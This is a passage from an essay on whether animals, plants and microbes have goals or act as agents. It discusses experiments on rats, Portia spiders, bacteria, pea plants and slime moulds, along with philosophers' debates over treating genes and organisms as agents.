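Either way, the rats that stopped pressing weren't tracking their fitness. The experimenters had caused the illness, and sucrose was still good food for a hungry animal.

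Balleine describes a standard test of the instrumental criterion, called contingency degradation. Suppose a rat has a 0.05 probability of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, with the same probability, in seconds when the rat doesn't press. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. If the rat then presses less, it is responding to how much pressing changes its chance of getting food.

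A rat can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites an early study in which damage to the insular cortex made rats less sensitive to a change in the value of the outcome but not to a change in what caused it. An experimenter who ran only one test would have concluded that this brain region is either necessary for goal-directed action or unimportant, depending on the test. Even in a healthy rat, goals and habits can both contribute to the same action. *Actions and Habits* (2018) describes a goal-directed system and a habit system that work in parallel and whose effects on behaviour add up.

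Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal needs causal learning to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but it might act on simpler beliefs and desires without being able to reason this way. For example, an animal might want food, believe there is some behind a rock and go there, but never learn that pressing a lever produces food. Okasha would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that we can't feasibly explain it without beliefs and desires.

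He admits that this is vaguer. It also makes the answer depend on how hard people have looked for a simpler explanation, whereas Dickinson's tests can be run on any animal that will learn to work for a reward. It seems best to treat passing both tests as good evidence that an animal has a goal, and failing the instrumental test as weak evidence that it has none.

### Spiders that seem to plan

Before a *Portia* spider sets off on a long detour to reach another spider, it turns slowly from side to side as though comparing routes. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) gave spiders two routes to a lure, and in some trials one route had a gap.

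Barrett uses this research to argue that the spiders don't plan. A spider scans backwards along a route from the prey. While it sees an unbroken horizontal line, it keeps turning in the same direction. When the line ends, it turns back towards the prey. Its gaze therefore settles on the complete route, and it walks towards whatever it has looked at most. It doesn't need to understand that it can't cross a gap.

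In a later experiment, spiders started from a small hole and could see only part of the apparatus. At first they were as likely to head for a pole that led nowhere as for one that led to the prey, and they corrected their course as they went. Barrett takes this to show that the spiders had been using the simple rule all along, and had looked like planners because they started on a high platform.

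More recent experiments suggest that the rule is at least incomplete. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species of jumping spider, including several kinds of *Portia*. From the top of a tower standing in water, which these spiders avoid, each spider could see two walkways, only one of which led to prey lures. The experimenters removed the lures once the spider had climbed down, so it couldn't find the correct walkway by looking back at them as it went. According to Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

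*Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) tested whether *Portia africana* takes a detour only when it has to. The spiders could always reach the prey lures by a winding walkway, and in half the trials also by a direct causeway. Without the causeway, 38 of 60 spiders chose the walkway, but with it only 11 of 60 did. When the display contained pieces of dead leaf instead of prey, none of 49 spiders chose the walkway.

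*Portia* also seems to remember what it has seen. In another experiment, a spider saw a lure, which a shutter then hid for 90 seconds. The spider was less likely to attack if a different kind of prey appeared afterward. Spiders were also less likely to finish a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two or from two to three in the meantime, though a change from three to six made no significant difference. Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* solves problems by using internal representations before it acts.

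The spiders must remember something, but not necessarily a plan. A spider could trace an unbroken line back from the prey, as Barrett describes, and remember only where the line began. This would explain both the 251 correct choices and the preference for a causeway. The newer detour experiments also used the high tower, so they don't resolve Barrett's objection that a spider in a forest can rarely see its whole route. An experiment could separate the explanations by offering two unbroken routes to the prey, one of which had become impassable for a reason the spider could see but line-tracing wouldn't detect.

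*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) warns against settling such questions by always preferring the simplest mechanism, and recommends choosing a starting hypothesis based on what we know about the species. *Portia* hunts varied and dangerous prey, and jumping spiders have learning and memory centres that are large for arachnids, so it would not be surprising if its hunting involved complex cognition.

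Even if *Portia* does plan, its plans are about prey. The lures in the causeway experiment were dead spiders that the experimenters had glued to cork discs and sprayed with lacquer. They would have made a poor meal, but *Portia* went to considerable trouble to reach them.

### Jays and plovers

Scrub jays store food and lose some of it to thieves. Okasha reports that the jays may delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and that they choose places the onlookers can't see. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argued that only beliefs, desires and memories could explain this. A rule such as "don't hide food while another bird is facing you" would explain the delay, but it would have to be extended to explain the choice of place.

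Okasha also mentions Carolyn Ristau's research on the broken-wing display of piping plovers. Ristau found that the display was highly sensitive to where the predator was and how it moved, and argued that the plover wants to lead the predator away from the young. If she is right, the reason Dennett called free-floating is, in this species, at least partly one that the bird has in mind.

The evidence for motives is stronger for these birds than for frogs or plankton, though Okasha doubts that we will ever have fully explicit criteria for deciding such cases. But the motives researchers attribute to the birds concern immediate goals. The jay wants to keep its food, and the plover wants the intruder to go away. Neither explanation requires a desire to leave descendants, and a jay that could never breed might guard its food just as carefully.

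### The wasp that checks her burrow

Researchers can also make an animal seem more mechanical than it is. In a well-known story, a female *Sphex* wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and checks inside. While she is inside, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches. She drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and supposedly repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

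Tarsitano and Andrew had to film and measure many scans to show that a simple rule might explain *Portia*, but the wasp's reputation for mindlessness spread largely by retelling. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the observation to the French entomologist Henri Fabre in 1879. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made it famous, and writers on cognition regularly used it as evidence that insect behaviour is rigid. Keijzer looked up the experiments, the last of which he found in a 1985 publication, and reports that their results conflict with the story's clear message.

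Even if a wasp rechecked her burrow every time an experimenter moved her cricket, that would not show that insects are rigid in general. A paralysed cricket would rarely move unless someone interfered, so ancestral wasps would have gained little from a special response to a moved cricket. Something might well have entered the burrow while the wasp was away, so repeating the check is a sensible rule, though an experimenter can exploit it. A wasp might follow this rule strictly and still be flexible about where to dig or how to find her way home.

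### When is function enough to predict behaviour?

If we know what a behaviour evolved to do, we can often predict it in conditions like those in which it evolved. In other conditions, we need to know the mechanism. For example, laboratory *Melittobia* wasps produce too few sons when they lay eggs among strangers, probably because they adjust the number of sons to how far they have travelled, and these wasps have never left home.

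Organisms can sometimes cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Cross and Jackson's spiders had never seen a glass tower or walkway, but they could still find their way to the prey. The apparatus had visible edges, solid paths and something that looked like a spider, and those were apparently the features that mattered.

A biologist who knows only a mechanism's function can't tell in advance which changes will make a prediction from that function fail, because that depends on which features the mechanism uses. The biologist can find out by varying one cue at a time, as Wright suggested doing with lamps, and by including some combinations that the animal's ancestors would never have met.

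## Do plants, bacteria and other simple organisms make decisions?

Biologists also vary cues to find out what guides organisms without a nervous system. They often describe the results in the same language they use for rats and spiders, writing that a root chooses between two patches of soil or that a bacterium decides to keep swimming. Whether such descriptions are literally true depends partly on how much we require of an agent.

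### Four concepts of an agent

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes four concepts, of which the first asks least and the last asks most:

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to merely having things happen to it.
- An intelligent agent, in the sense used in artificial intelligence research, detects what is around it and changes its behaviour in response.
- A rational agent, in the economists' sense, chooses consistently enough to behave as if it were maximizing some quantity.
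- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

A rat that reaches for a lever is a minimal agent because the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat. If a scientist moves the rat's paw, the rat isn't doing anything. Hearts and mitochondria are also minimal agents, but a species that goes extinct is not, because extinction happens to a species when its members die.

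Okasha thinks virtually all organisms are intelligent agents, in a broad sense that also covers thermostats and the immune system. Plants and bacteria make decisions in this sense. However, he takes everyone to agree that a bacterium swimming towards oxygen isn't acting on a belief that the oxygen is there. It is less obvious whether simple organisms choose consistently and whether they can learn.

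These questions are about what organisms can do now, not why their traits evolved. Okasha points out that the literal claim, that organisms really are agents, would still be true of organisms made in a laboratory.

### How a bacterium swims towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. It finds food by comparing concentrations over time as it swims:

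1. Motors in the cell's surface turn its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forwards. Such a run typically lasts about a second.
2. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, largely random direction.
3. Receptors on the cell's surface control how often this happens. They activate an enzyme, CheA, which adds phosphate to a protein called CheY. CheY then drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to reverse. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so the cell tumbles less and its runs get longer.
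4. Meanwhile, a second enzyme, CheR, keeps attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. A third, CheB, removes them, and works faster when CheA is active. After a rise in the attractant, methyl groups therefore build up until the cell is tumbling as often as before.

Methylation works as a short memory. It changes over several seconds, while binding changes almost at once, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. If the cell is swimming towards the source, binding increases faster than methylation can offset it, and the run continues.

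This is enough to move the cell in the right direction. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when they take it up the gradient and 1 second when they take it down. If it sets off in each direction equally often, a typical pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. With two tumbles, this takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell moves towards the source at about

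(30 − 20) / 2.7 ≈ 3.7 micrometres a second

although it never steers towards anything.

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a stronger solution of an attractant. The concentration was then the same everywhere, so no direction was better than another. The bacteria still swam smoothly for a while before they resumed their usual tumbling.

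"It decides to swim on" is a fair summary of this behaviour if it means that the length of a run depends on whether conditions have been improving. It also suggests why the mechanism evolved, since cells that stayed longer on good courses would have found more food. But we can't infer from it what the bacterium detects. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and ignores some that it can. We also can't use the summary to predict what happens when a protein in the mechanism is missing. Mutants without CheR hardly ever tumble, and mutants without CheB tumble almost all the time.

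*E. coli* also "chooses" between sugars. When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, two regulatory proteins turn on the genes for digesting lactose. In *Biological agency*, a critique published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) prefer to describe this switch as multistability, meaning that a system can settle into more than one stable state. A layer of fluid heated from below can also switch between patterns of flow, and they ask how anyone who credits the bacterium with agency can deny it to the fluid.

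One answer is that the bacterium's switch has a function. The switch spread because it matched the cell's enzymes to the available sugar, and no such history explains the patterns in the fluid. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this answer, because it relies only on natural selection. Still, the fluid example shows that switching between states is not enough to count as a decision.

### Roots that gamble and seedlings that may learn

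A pea plant can grow more roots in one place than in another, so biologists can offer it a choice. Risk sensitivity theory predicts how an organism should choose between a steady supply of food and a variable one with the same average. Suppose a plant needs 5 units of nutrient to set seed. In poor soil, a steady patch supplies 4 units, which is never enough, while a variable patch supplies 2 or 6 with equal probability and so is enough half the time. In rich soil, the steady patch supplies 7 units, which is always enough, while the variable patch supplies 4 or 10 and so falls short half the time. The plant should therefore grow more roots in the variable patch only when the soil is poor.

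Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, divided the roots of each plant between two pots. The nutrient concentration was constant in one pot and varied around the same average in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low and in the constant pot when it was high, as risk sensitivity theory predicts.

But Dener and colleagues pointed out that the plants might do this without any adaptation to risk, because root growth isn't proportional to nitrogen. Suppose a root grows 0, 1 or 4 centimetres when it gets 0, 1 or 2 units of nitrogen. A supply that alternates between 0 and 2 units then produces an average of 2 centimetres, while a steady supply of 1 unit produces 1. If growth levels off at higher concentrations, say at 12, 15 and 16 centimetres for 8, 9 and 10 units, a steady 9 units produces 15 centimetres, while alternating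 between 8 and 10 produces an average of 14. Each root would be responding only to the nitrogen it had at the time, but the plant as a whole would seem to take risks when nitrogen was scarce and avoid them when it was plentiful.

A simple rule may be enough to explain why the plants' behavior fits the strategic prediction, as with fig wasps that lay most of their sons first. Researchers could test this by measuring how roots grow at many steady concentrations and calculating whether those responses alone predict the plants' preferences.

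A pea that had learned what one event signals about another would be a more sophisticated agent. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano et al., 2016) reported this kind of learning in pea seedlings grown in Y-shaped mazes. During three days of training, a fan always came on before a light, in the same arm as the light for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. Seedlings normally grow towards the place where light last appeared, and all the control seedlings did so. In the test, the trained seedlings received only the fan, placed so that it signalled light in the other arm. 62 per cent of the same-arm group and 69 per cent of the opposite-arm group grew into the arm the fan indicated.

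Markel (2020, *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*) repeated the experiment with more seedlings and a fully blinded analysis, and did not find the effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. The original figures of 62 and 69 per cent are impressive compared with a control group in which no seedling grew that way, but much less so if untrained seedlings sometimes do. Until an independent laboratory replicates the result with blinded scoring, there is little reason to believe that peas learn by association.

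### A slime mould's inconsistent choices

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that spreads over its food. It avoids light, so experimenters can test whether it moves to a richer food in the light or a poorer one in the dark. Latty and Beekman (2011), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered slime moulds foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit.

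The slime moulds passed one of the economists' tests, because they didn't prefer food A to B, B to C and C to A. They failed another, because their preference for one of two foods increased when Latty and Beekman added a third, inferior food. An agent that gave each food a fixed value would not do this, so Latty and Beekman concluded that slime moulds value each food by comparing it with the others on offer.

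People and other animals make similar choices, but the slime mould shows that these choices don't require a brain. It also shows that an organism can be an intelligent agent, responding flexibly to food and light, without fully meeting economists' standard of rationality.

The inconsistency may not reduce fitness. The presence of an inferior food might carry information about a slime mould's surroundings, as the presence of aphids did for the bird choosing between a grub and a caterpillar. But this is only a guess unless someone shows that poor food was informative where slime moulds evolved.

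### Is this cognition?

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas thinks plants are literally intelligent. In *Aspects of Plant Intelligence* (2003), he defined plant intelligence as growth and development that vary adaptively during the plant's lifetime. Peas that grow their roots where the nutrients are would meet this definition. The cell biologist Dennis Bray argues in *Wetware* (2009) that proteins in single cells form circuits that carry out computations, and that the state of these circuits gives a cell a kind of internal image of its surroundings. The methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors are a simple example, since they depend on recent chemical concentrations and affect what the cell does next.

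Taiz and colleagues (2019) took the opposite side in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. They drew on research suggesting that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have brains complex enough for consciousness, and argued that plants have no comparable structure. This is a good reason to doubt that a pea feels anything, but Trewavas's definition of intelligence doesn't mention consciousness, so a plant could meet it without being conscious.

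In *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, Stankozi suggests that the two sides disagree because people who start from the human case tend to set a very high bar for agency, while people who start with organisms like bacteria tend to set a low one. She recommends moving between the two approaches, since each explains some things better than the other.

DiFrisco and Gawne object to the idea that bacteria have a small amount of the agency that people have. Birds evolved flight gradually, they say, but it would not help to claim that their wingless ancestors could already fly a little. The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that they are merely forbidding a wider use of the word "agency". He thinks deliberate human action could be a special and very complex case of something all organisms do.

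The example of flight shows that a trait's precursors need not be weaker versions of the trait, but not that agency is like flight in this respect. To settle that, one would have to identify what bacteria and people share and show that it explains something about both. A bacterium's methylation and a person's memory both carry information from the past into present behaviour, but we may learn very little about one by studying the other.

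Describing microbes in human terms may also limit what biologists look for. In *Anthropomorphism in science* (2010), the microbiologist Julian Davies criticized colleagues for doing this. Biologists commonly call antibiotics weapons, for example, but at low concentrations antibiotics can change the activity of many bacterial genes without killing the cell. Someone who thought of them only as weapons might not look for such effects.

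### Does agency explain new traits?

Some biologists and philosophers want to use the concept of agency for more than describing behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that it can fill gaps left by research centred on genes, including how traits develop and where new ones come from. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets.

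Much of their case concerns plasticity, the ability of organisms with the same genes to develop differently in different conditions. Moczek (2022) explains how plasticity could help new traits evolve in *When the end modifies its means*. In a vertebrate embryo, muscle precursors settle where bones are forming, motor neurons survive only if they end up near muscle, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. If a bone grows to an unusual shape, the muscles, nerves and vessels can therefore adjust to it without further mutations.

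One of Moczek's examples is *Polypterus*, a fish that can breathe air. Researchers raised some of these fish with so little water that they had to walk on their front fins. The fish developed a different gait and posture, and their skeletons changed in ways that partly resemble changes seen in fossils from when vertebrates moved onto land. Tadpoles from species that normally eat detritus develop somewhat different guts if they have to eat meat, and some of the differences resemble those in species that evolved to be carnivores. Moczek infers that a new form may first appear as a response to new conditions and later be stabilized by genetic changes.

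This could be true whether or not one calls it agency. *The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (2024), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that biologists have long discussed plasticity and that "biological agency" is only a new name for it. Okasha similarly told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity.

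DiFrisco and Gawne go further and argue that the concept has no use in biology outside psychology. Their argument has three main parts.

Sultan and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by making adaptive responses. DiFrisco and Gawne ask how anyone can tell which responses are adaptive without referring to selection. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. The behaviour looks self-destructive, and the only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to see whether males that mate this way leave more offspring. If a goal is whatever selection favoured, the concept of agency adds nothing to the concept of adaptation. If defenders of agency mean something else by a goal, they need to show that their definition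 leads to different predictions.

Next, they deny that sensitivity to context requires a new kind of explanation. A stem cell may become different types of cell depending on signals from surrounding tissue. Biologists explain this by including the signals in the mechanism, and the same approach would work for *Polypterus*. For instance, they could look for the effects of load on growing bone, and then of bone on muscle.

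Finally, they ask what it means for a whole organism to control its parts. Biologists test causes by changing one thing and seeing what else changes, but nobody can change a whole organism without changing any of its parts. When researchers have looked closely at behaviour that seems to be controlled by the whole animal, they have often found a particular mechanism behind it. In mammals, for example, one group of neurons in the brain largely controls the daily rhythm of activity.

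These arguments count against agency as an extra cause, but not against Moczek's suggestion that plasticity can lead evolution. DiFrisco and Gawne's mechanisms could produce exactly the adjustments he describes. The test of his suggestion is whether lineages that move into new conditions tend to evolve in the same direction that their ancestors' development would have shifted under those conditions. The fish and tadpoles are encouraging examples, but they can't show how common this is.

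### What the defenders reply

Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood her. She regards agency as the physical result of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and thinks researchers can test whether it exists. Some other defenders of biological agency make larger claims. *Forces, friction and fractionation* (Buskell and Currie, 2017) reports that Walsh wants biologists to see the living world as fundamentally made up of purposive organisms.

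Ball agrees that the larger claims would need strong evidence, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation rather than something to explain. He compares it to photosynthesis, which is a real process and a useful word even though each step can be described as light absorption or electron transfer. He also argues that natural selection can't be used to predict what a particular fox will do, because an evolutionary explanation is available whether it chases a hare, decides that the chase isn't worth the effort, or stays with its cubs.

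Ball is right that explaining why foxes evolved to hunt doesn't explain how a fox decides what to do. But DiFrisco and Gawne accept both kinds of explanation, which Mayr called ultimate and proximate, and would leave the fox's decision to neuroscientists. The comparison with photosynthesis is more useful because it shows what agency would need to become a scientific concept. Biologists can measure the light a leaf absorbs and the oxygen it gives off, and can apply the same measurements to algae. Quanta Magazine concedes that no comparable theory of agency exists yet. Henry Potter, one of the researchers it interviewed, thinks the main task is to develop ways of measuring different dimensions of agency.

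Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. To test whether something is even a candidate for having goals, they propose imagining it moved to a random place in its normal environment and asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. A bacterium usually could, as could most plants and animals. A heart could not, because it works only when connected correctly to the rest of the body. Some stretches of DNA pass the test within a cell because they carry the instructions for copying themselves, but an ordinary gene fails.

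This test helps capture the autonomy that sets organisms apart from their parts. Okasha thinks none of his four concepts does this, since cells and immune systems also respond flexibly to their surroundings. But the test has awkward results for social insects. A honeybee colony passes, while a worker seems more like an organ because she can't found a colony of her own when moved away from the hive. Yet biologists successfully predicted sex ratios in ants by asking what the workers, as distinct from the queen, would gain.

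Bourrat and Barron can allow for this, because they treat the usefulness of goal talk as a separate question. A heart is a poor candidate for having goals, but it is fine to say that it is for pumping blood, because the phrase is short and can suggest hypotheses about how the heart works. They warn that such talk can also hide important details. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which made it harder to see how far the workers collectively control her.

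## When does talk of agents mislead biologists?

Talk of goals misled biologists about worker bees, and Godfrey-Smith thinks talk of agents generally risks such mistakes. According to Veit, Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2009 that the agential view of evolution was "something of a trap", useful in some contexts but liable to mislead people about the foundations of the subject.

### What Godfrey-Smith objects to

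Godfrey-Smith objects to the belief that evolution itself is a contest between underlying agents, which pursue their agendas and persist while the bodies around them come and go. His critics thought his objection was broader, but in his reply to the reviews by Dennett and colleagues he explained that he did not object to selection, adaptation or optimality.

Suppose a biologist gives an ordinary account of selection: fur became thicker over the generations because foxes with thick fur survived cold winters better. Another uses optimality reasoning to calculate which thickness best balances warmth and weight. Godfrey-Smith has no objection to either. He would object to a third who added that the genes for thick fur had been competing to outlast their rivals all along, and had used foxes to do it.

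He admits that the belief in contending agents has no sharp boundary with other ideas, such as the idea that organisms are like artefacts, or that they fit their environments as keys fit locks. He thinks each of these probably has its own mixture of good and bad effects.

### Darwinian paranoia

The biologist Richard Francis coined the term "Darwinian paranoia" in 2004 for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by "reasons, plots, and strategies". Godfrey-Smith adopted the term and suggested that the tendency might be strong because thinking about agents engages people's well-developed skills for dealing with one another. An explanation that mentions an agenda then feels complete in a way that a list of causes does not. If the agenda turns out to be wrong, people look for a different one.

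Veit supports this with psychological evidence. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved in and out of a large square. The viewers attributed intentions and goals to the shapes. Veit also describes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a ventriloquist who brings an orangutan puppet to his lectures. Graziano argues that people in the audience can't help feeling that the puppet is aware of them, even though they all know it has no mind.

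These examples show that people readily see agents where there are none, but not that they draw false conclusions as a result. Heider and Simmel designed the film to suggest a story, so viewers who described one had understood it, and presumably none of them left believing that triangles have desires. A more informative test would be to give biologists a problem where thinking about strategy suggests the wrong answer, and see whether those who had been thinking about agents took longer to find the right one.

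Godfrey-Smith also thinks that small, hidden agents such as genes, demons and Freud's id have a special appeal. David Queller doubts this, because gods seem to have a stronger hold on people's minds than imps do. He suspects that critics dislike selfish genes mainly because the genes appear to organize bad behaviour. He adds that biologists treated organisms as agents long before they treated genes that way, so if the habit is harmful, the harm did not begin with genes.

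### Dennett asks for examples

Dennett expected Godfrey-Smith's book to contain many examples of biologists who had followed false leads or missed a simpler truth because they thought about agents. He found none. He found plenty in Francis's book, but thought that most of them rested on a rhetorical trick he called "rathering", which is to claim that one explanation is true rather than the one orthodox biologists accept, when both could be true. Someone would be rathering if they said that Mayr's warbler left New Hampshire because a mass of cold air had arrived, rather than because its ancestors would have starved had they stayed.

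Queller defended talk of agents because, in his own work as a biologist, it had quickly led him to hypotheses such as his answer to the puzzle about full and half siblings. He also said where it fails. It doesn't help with genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies that happens by chance. In a population of ten animals, a new version of a gene that has no effect on fitness has one chance in twenty of eventually replacing all the other versions. If that happens, a biologist who arrives later will find every animal carrying it, and any purpose the biologist proposes for it will be wrong. High mutation rates, or steady migration from a population under different selection, can also keep organisms from being well adapted.

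Queller's other warning concerns the way genes produce traits. Nobody could work out from strategy alone why so many people in malarial regions have sickle-cell disease. He calls this a failure of knowledge, not of the metaphor, since a population geneticist who didn't know about the heterozygotes would also get the wrong answer. This is true, but the problem is easier to overlook when we treat people as agents. The geneticist has to enter a fitness for each genotype, and so has to ask what heterozygotes are like, while someone who asks what a person "wants" doesn't.

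Godfrey-Smith answered that if talk of agents is only a method that has worked so far, no argument of principle can count against it. Judging the method would require a thorough tally of the good and bad results of research guided by it, and a comparison with other methods. He conceded that his book contained no such tally, but Dennett and Queller did not provide one either. Queller's remark that optimality methods work remarkably often is an expert's impression, and people tend to remember their successes.

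Talk of agents misled many biologists for much of the twentieth century, when they assumed that animals behave for the good of their species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes how this tradition ended abruptly in the 1960s, largely because George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups was usually too weak to produce such behaviour. A biologist who treated the species as an agent would expect it to keep its cooperators and produce more females than males, and both predictions would usually be wrong. However, Godfrey-Smith notes that Williams, Maynard Smith and Hamilton developed the gene's-eye view as an antidote to this thinking. The mistake was to treat the wrong thing as an agent, and biologists corrected it partly by asking what a different agent would gain.

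### Helpers that never help their own kind

Godfrey-Smith accepts that help that lowers the helper's own fitness can survive if its benefits go mostly to individuals that tend to pass the helping behaviour on. He thinks people who believe in underlying agents turn this into the stronger claim that help survives because a selfish gene, present in both the helper and the helped, collects the benefits. He uses a thought experiment from Fletcher and Doebeli's *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) to show that this claim is false.

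Imagine bacteria that can make an enzyme useful to their neighbours. Two genes control production. Version A of the first gene and version B of the second each switch it on, while versions a and b don't. Cells with both A and B die, which leaves two types of helper, Ab and aB, and one type that never helps, ab. An experimenter always pairs Ab cells with aB cells, and ab cells with one another.

Suppose that a cell has two offspring if it neither gives nor receives help, and that a helper gives up one offspring to provide its partner with three:

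| Cell | Partner | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| **Ab** | aB | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 |
| **aB** | Ab | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 |
| **ab** | ab | 2 |

The ratio of helpers to non-helpers doubles every generation. If 1 per cent of the cells carry A and 1 per cent carry B at the start, helpers will be in the majority after six generations and exceed 99 per cent after thirteen. Both genes spread, even though no carrier of either gene ever helps another carrier of the same gene.

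The pairing is essential. If cells met at random and a proportion *p* of them were helpers, every cell would receive 3*p* on average. Helpers would have 1 + 3*p* offspring and non-helpers 2 + 3*p*, so helping would die out. Let *h* be the chance that a helper's partner helps, and *n* the chance that a non-helper's partner does. Helping then spreads if

3(*h* − *n*) > 1

In the experiment *h* is 1 and *n* is 0. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, with *h* − *n* in place of relatedness. Fletcher and Doebeli derive a similar rule for larger groups and conclude that altruism requires a tendency for carriers of helping genes to receive more help than others do, wherever it comes from. They call this tendency assortment, and kinship is one way to produce it.

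Even suicidal help can spread under their scheme. Suppose a cell has to burst to release the enzyme, and each carrier of A or B bursts with probability one-half. A survivor has *b* offspring if its partner burst, and otherwise none. A carrier therefore averages ½ × ½ × *b*, or *b*/4, offspring. If ab cells still have two offspring each, the suicidal genes spread whenever *b* is more than 8.

Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who thought altruism needed a selfish beneficiary would look for one here, fail to find it, and wrongly expect the helpers to disappear. He anticipates the obvious reply that this is reciprocity, because each helper gives up one and gets three back, but he regards reciprocity as part of ordinary thinking about selection, which needs no underlying agent. Calling A and B selfish beneficiaries or a partnership only restates that they do well or that they meet.

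Neither cell responds to what the other does, so they are not reciprocating in the usual sense. Fletcher and Doebeli see reciprocity as one more way of producing assortment. An animal that plays tit for tat, for example, helps those who helped it last time and refuses the rest, so helpers receive more help. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, argues that their approach counts reciprocal help as genuine altruism and therefore amounts to a new concept of altruism.

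Strategic reasoning gives the right answer if the strategist knows how the experimenter forms the pairs. If an Ab cell stopped helping, the experimenter would pair it with another non-helper, and it would have two offspring instead of four. A strategist that knew this would help, but one that assumed the cell would keep its partner would expect five offspring and stop helping.

The thought experiment therefore refutes the idea that help has to reach copies of the helper's own genes. It also shows how Dennett's question "who benefits?" can mislead someone who assumes the answer must be a single gene. But it doesn't show that biologists should stop treating organisms as agents. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial, and its closest natural counterparts are partnerships between species. For example, a fig that feeds its pollinating wasps is not feeding copies of its own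 genes. Biologists who think in terms of agents readily describe this as a bargain.

### The cheats that were useful

Veit tried to supply the examples Dennett had asked for. Two are from microbiology, and in both he thinks the word "cheat" made it harder for biologists to see what was happening.

When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in a beaker of broth, mutants soon appear that produce a glue. Their daughter cells stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise that live in the mat without making any glue. These "cheats" multiply quickly, and the mat falls apart. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might also help mats reproduce, because they don't stick and so can leave to found new mats elsewhere, as seeds do for a plant. In an experiment by Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014), groups whose life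 cycle used the cheats reached higher fitness than groups whose life cycle removed them.

Veit finds this idea almost obvious in hindsight, and suspects that biologists overlooked it because a cheat sounds like a problem. He may be right, but he doesn't name anyone who considered the idea and dropped it for that reason. Rainey and Kerr arrived at the idea while using the word, and even titled their paper *Cheats as first propagules*. Treating the mat as an agent might even have helped, since someone who imagined a mat "trying" to reproduce would soon ask what it could use as seeds.

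Veit's other microbe is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into fruiting bodies when they starve, though only some survive, as spores. One strain was a cheat: it couldn't make working spores alone, but could when it shared a fruiting body with a normal strain. In laboratory populations, this strain caused cooperation to collapse. It then evolved into a new type that could make spores without help and outcompeted the others. Its period as a cheat seems to have been a step towards something new, because the new type had not simply repaired the old defect.

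The theoretical biologist Corina Tarnita, from whom Veit took this example, points out that models of cooperation usually include just two strategies and rarely allow for innovations, although microbes mutate quickly enough for innovations to matter. She recommends replacing the terms "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers".

Tarnita is right that strategic reasoning can identify the best option on a list but can't predict what evolution will add to the list. Renaming the types would not fix this, because a model with only producers and non-producers would also fail to predict the third type, as would a population-genetic model with two alleles. Tarnita's names might still help, because "cheat" implies disapproval as well as choice. But a biologist can treat a cell as an agent without disapproving of it, so these two cases are stronger evidence against loaded words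 than against treating cells as agents.

### Must something persist?

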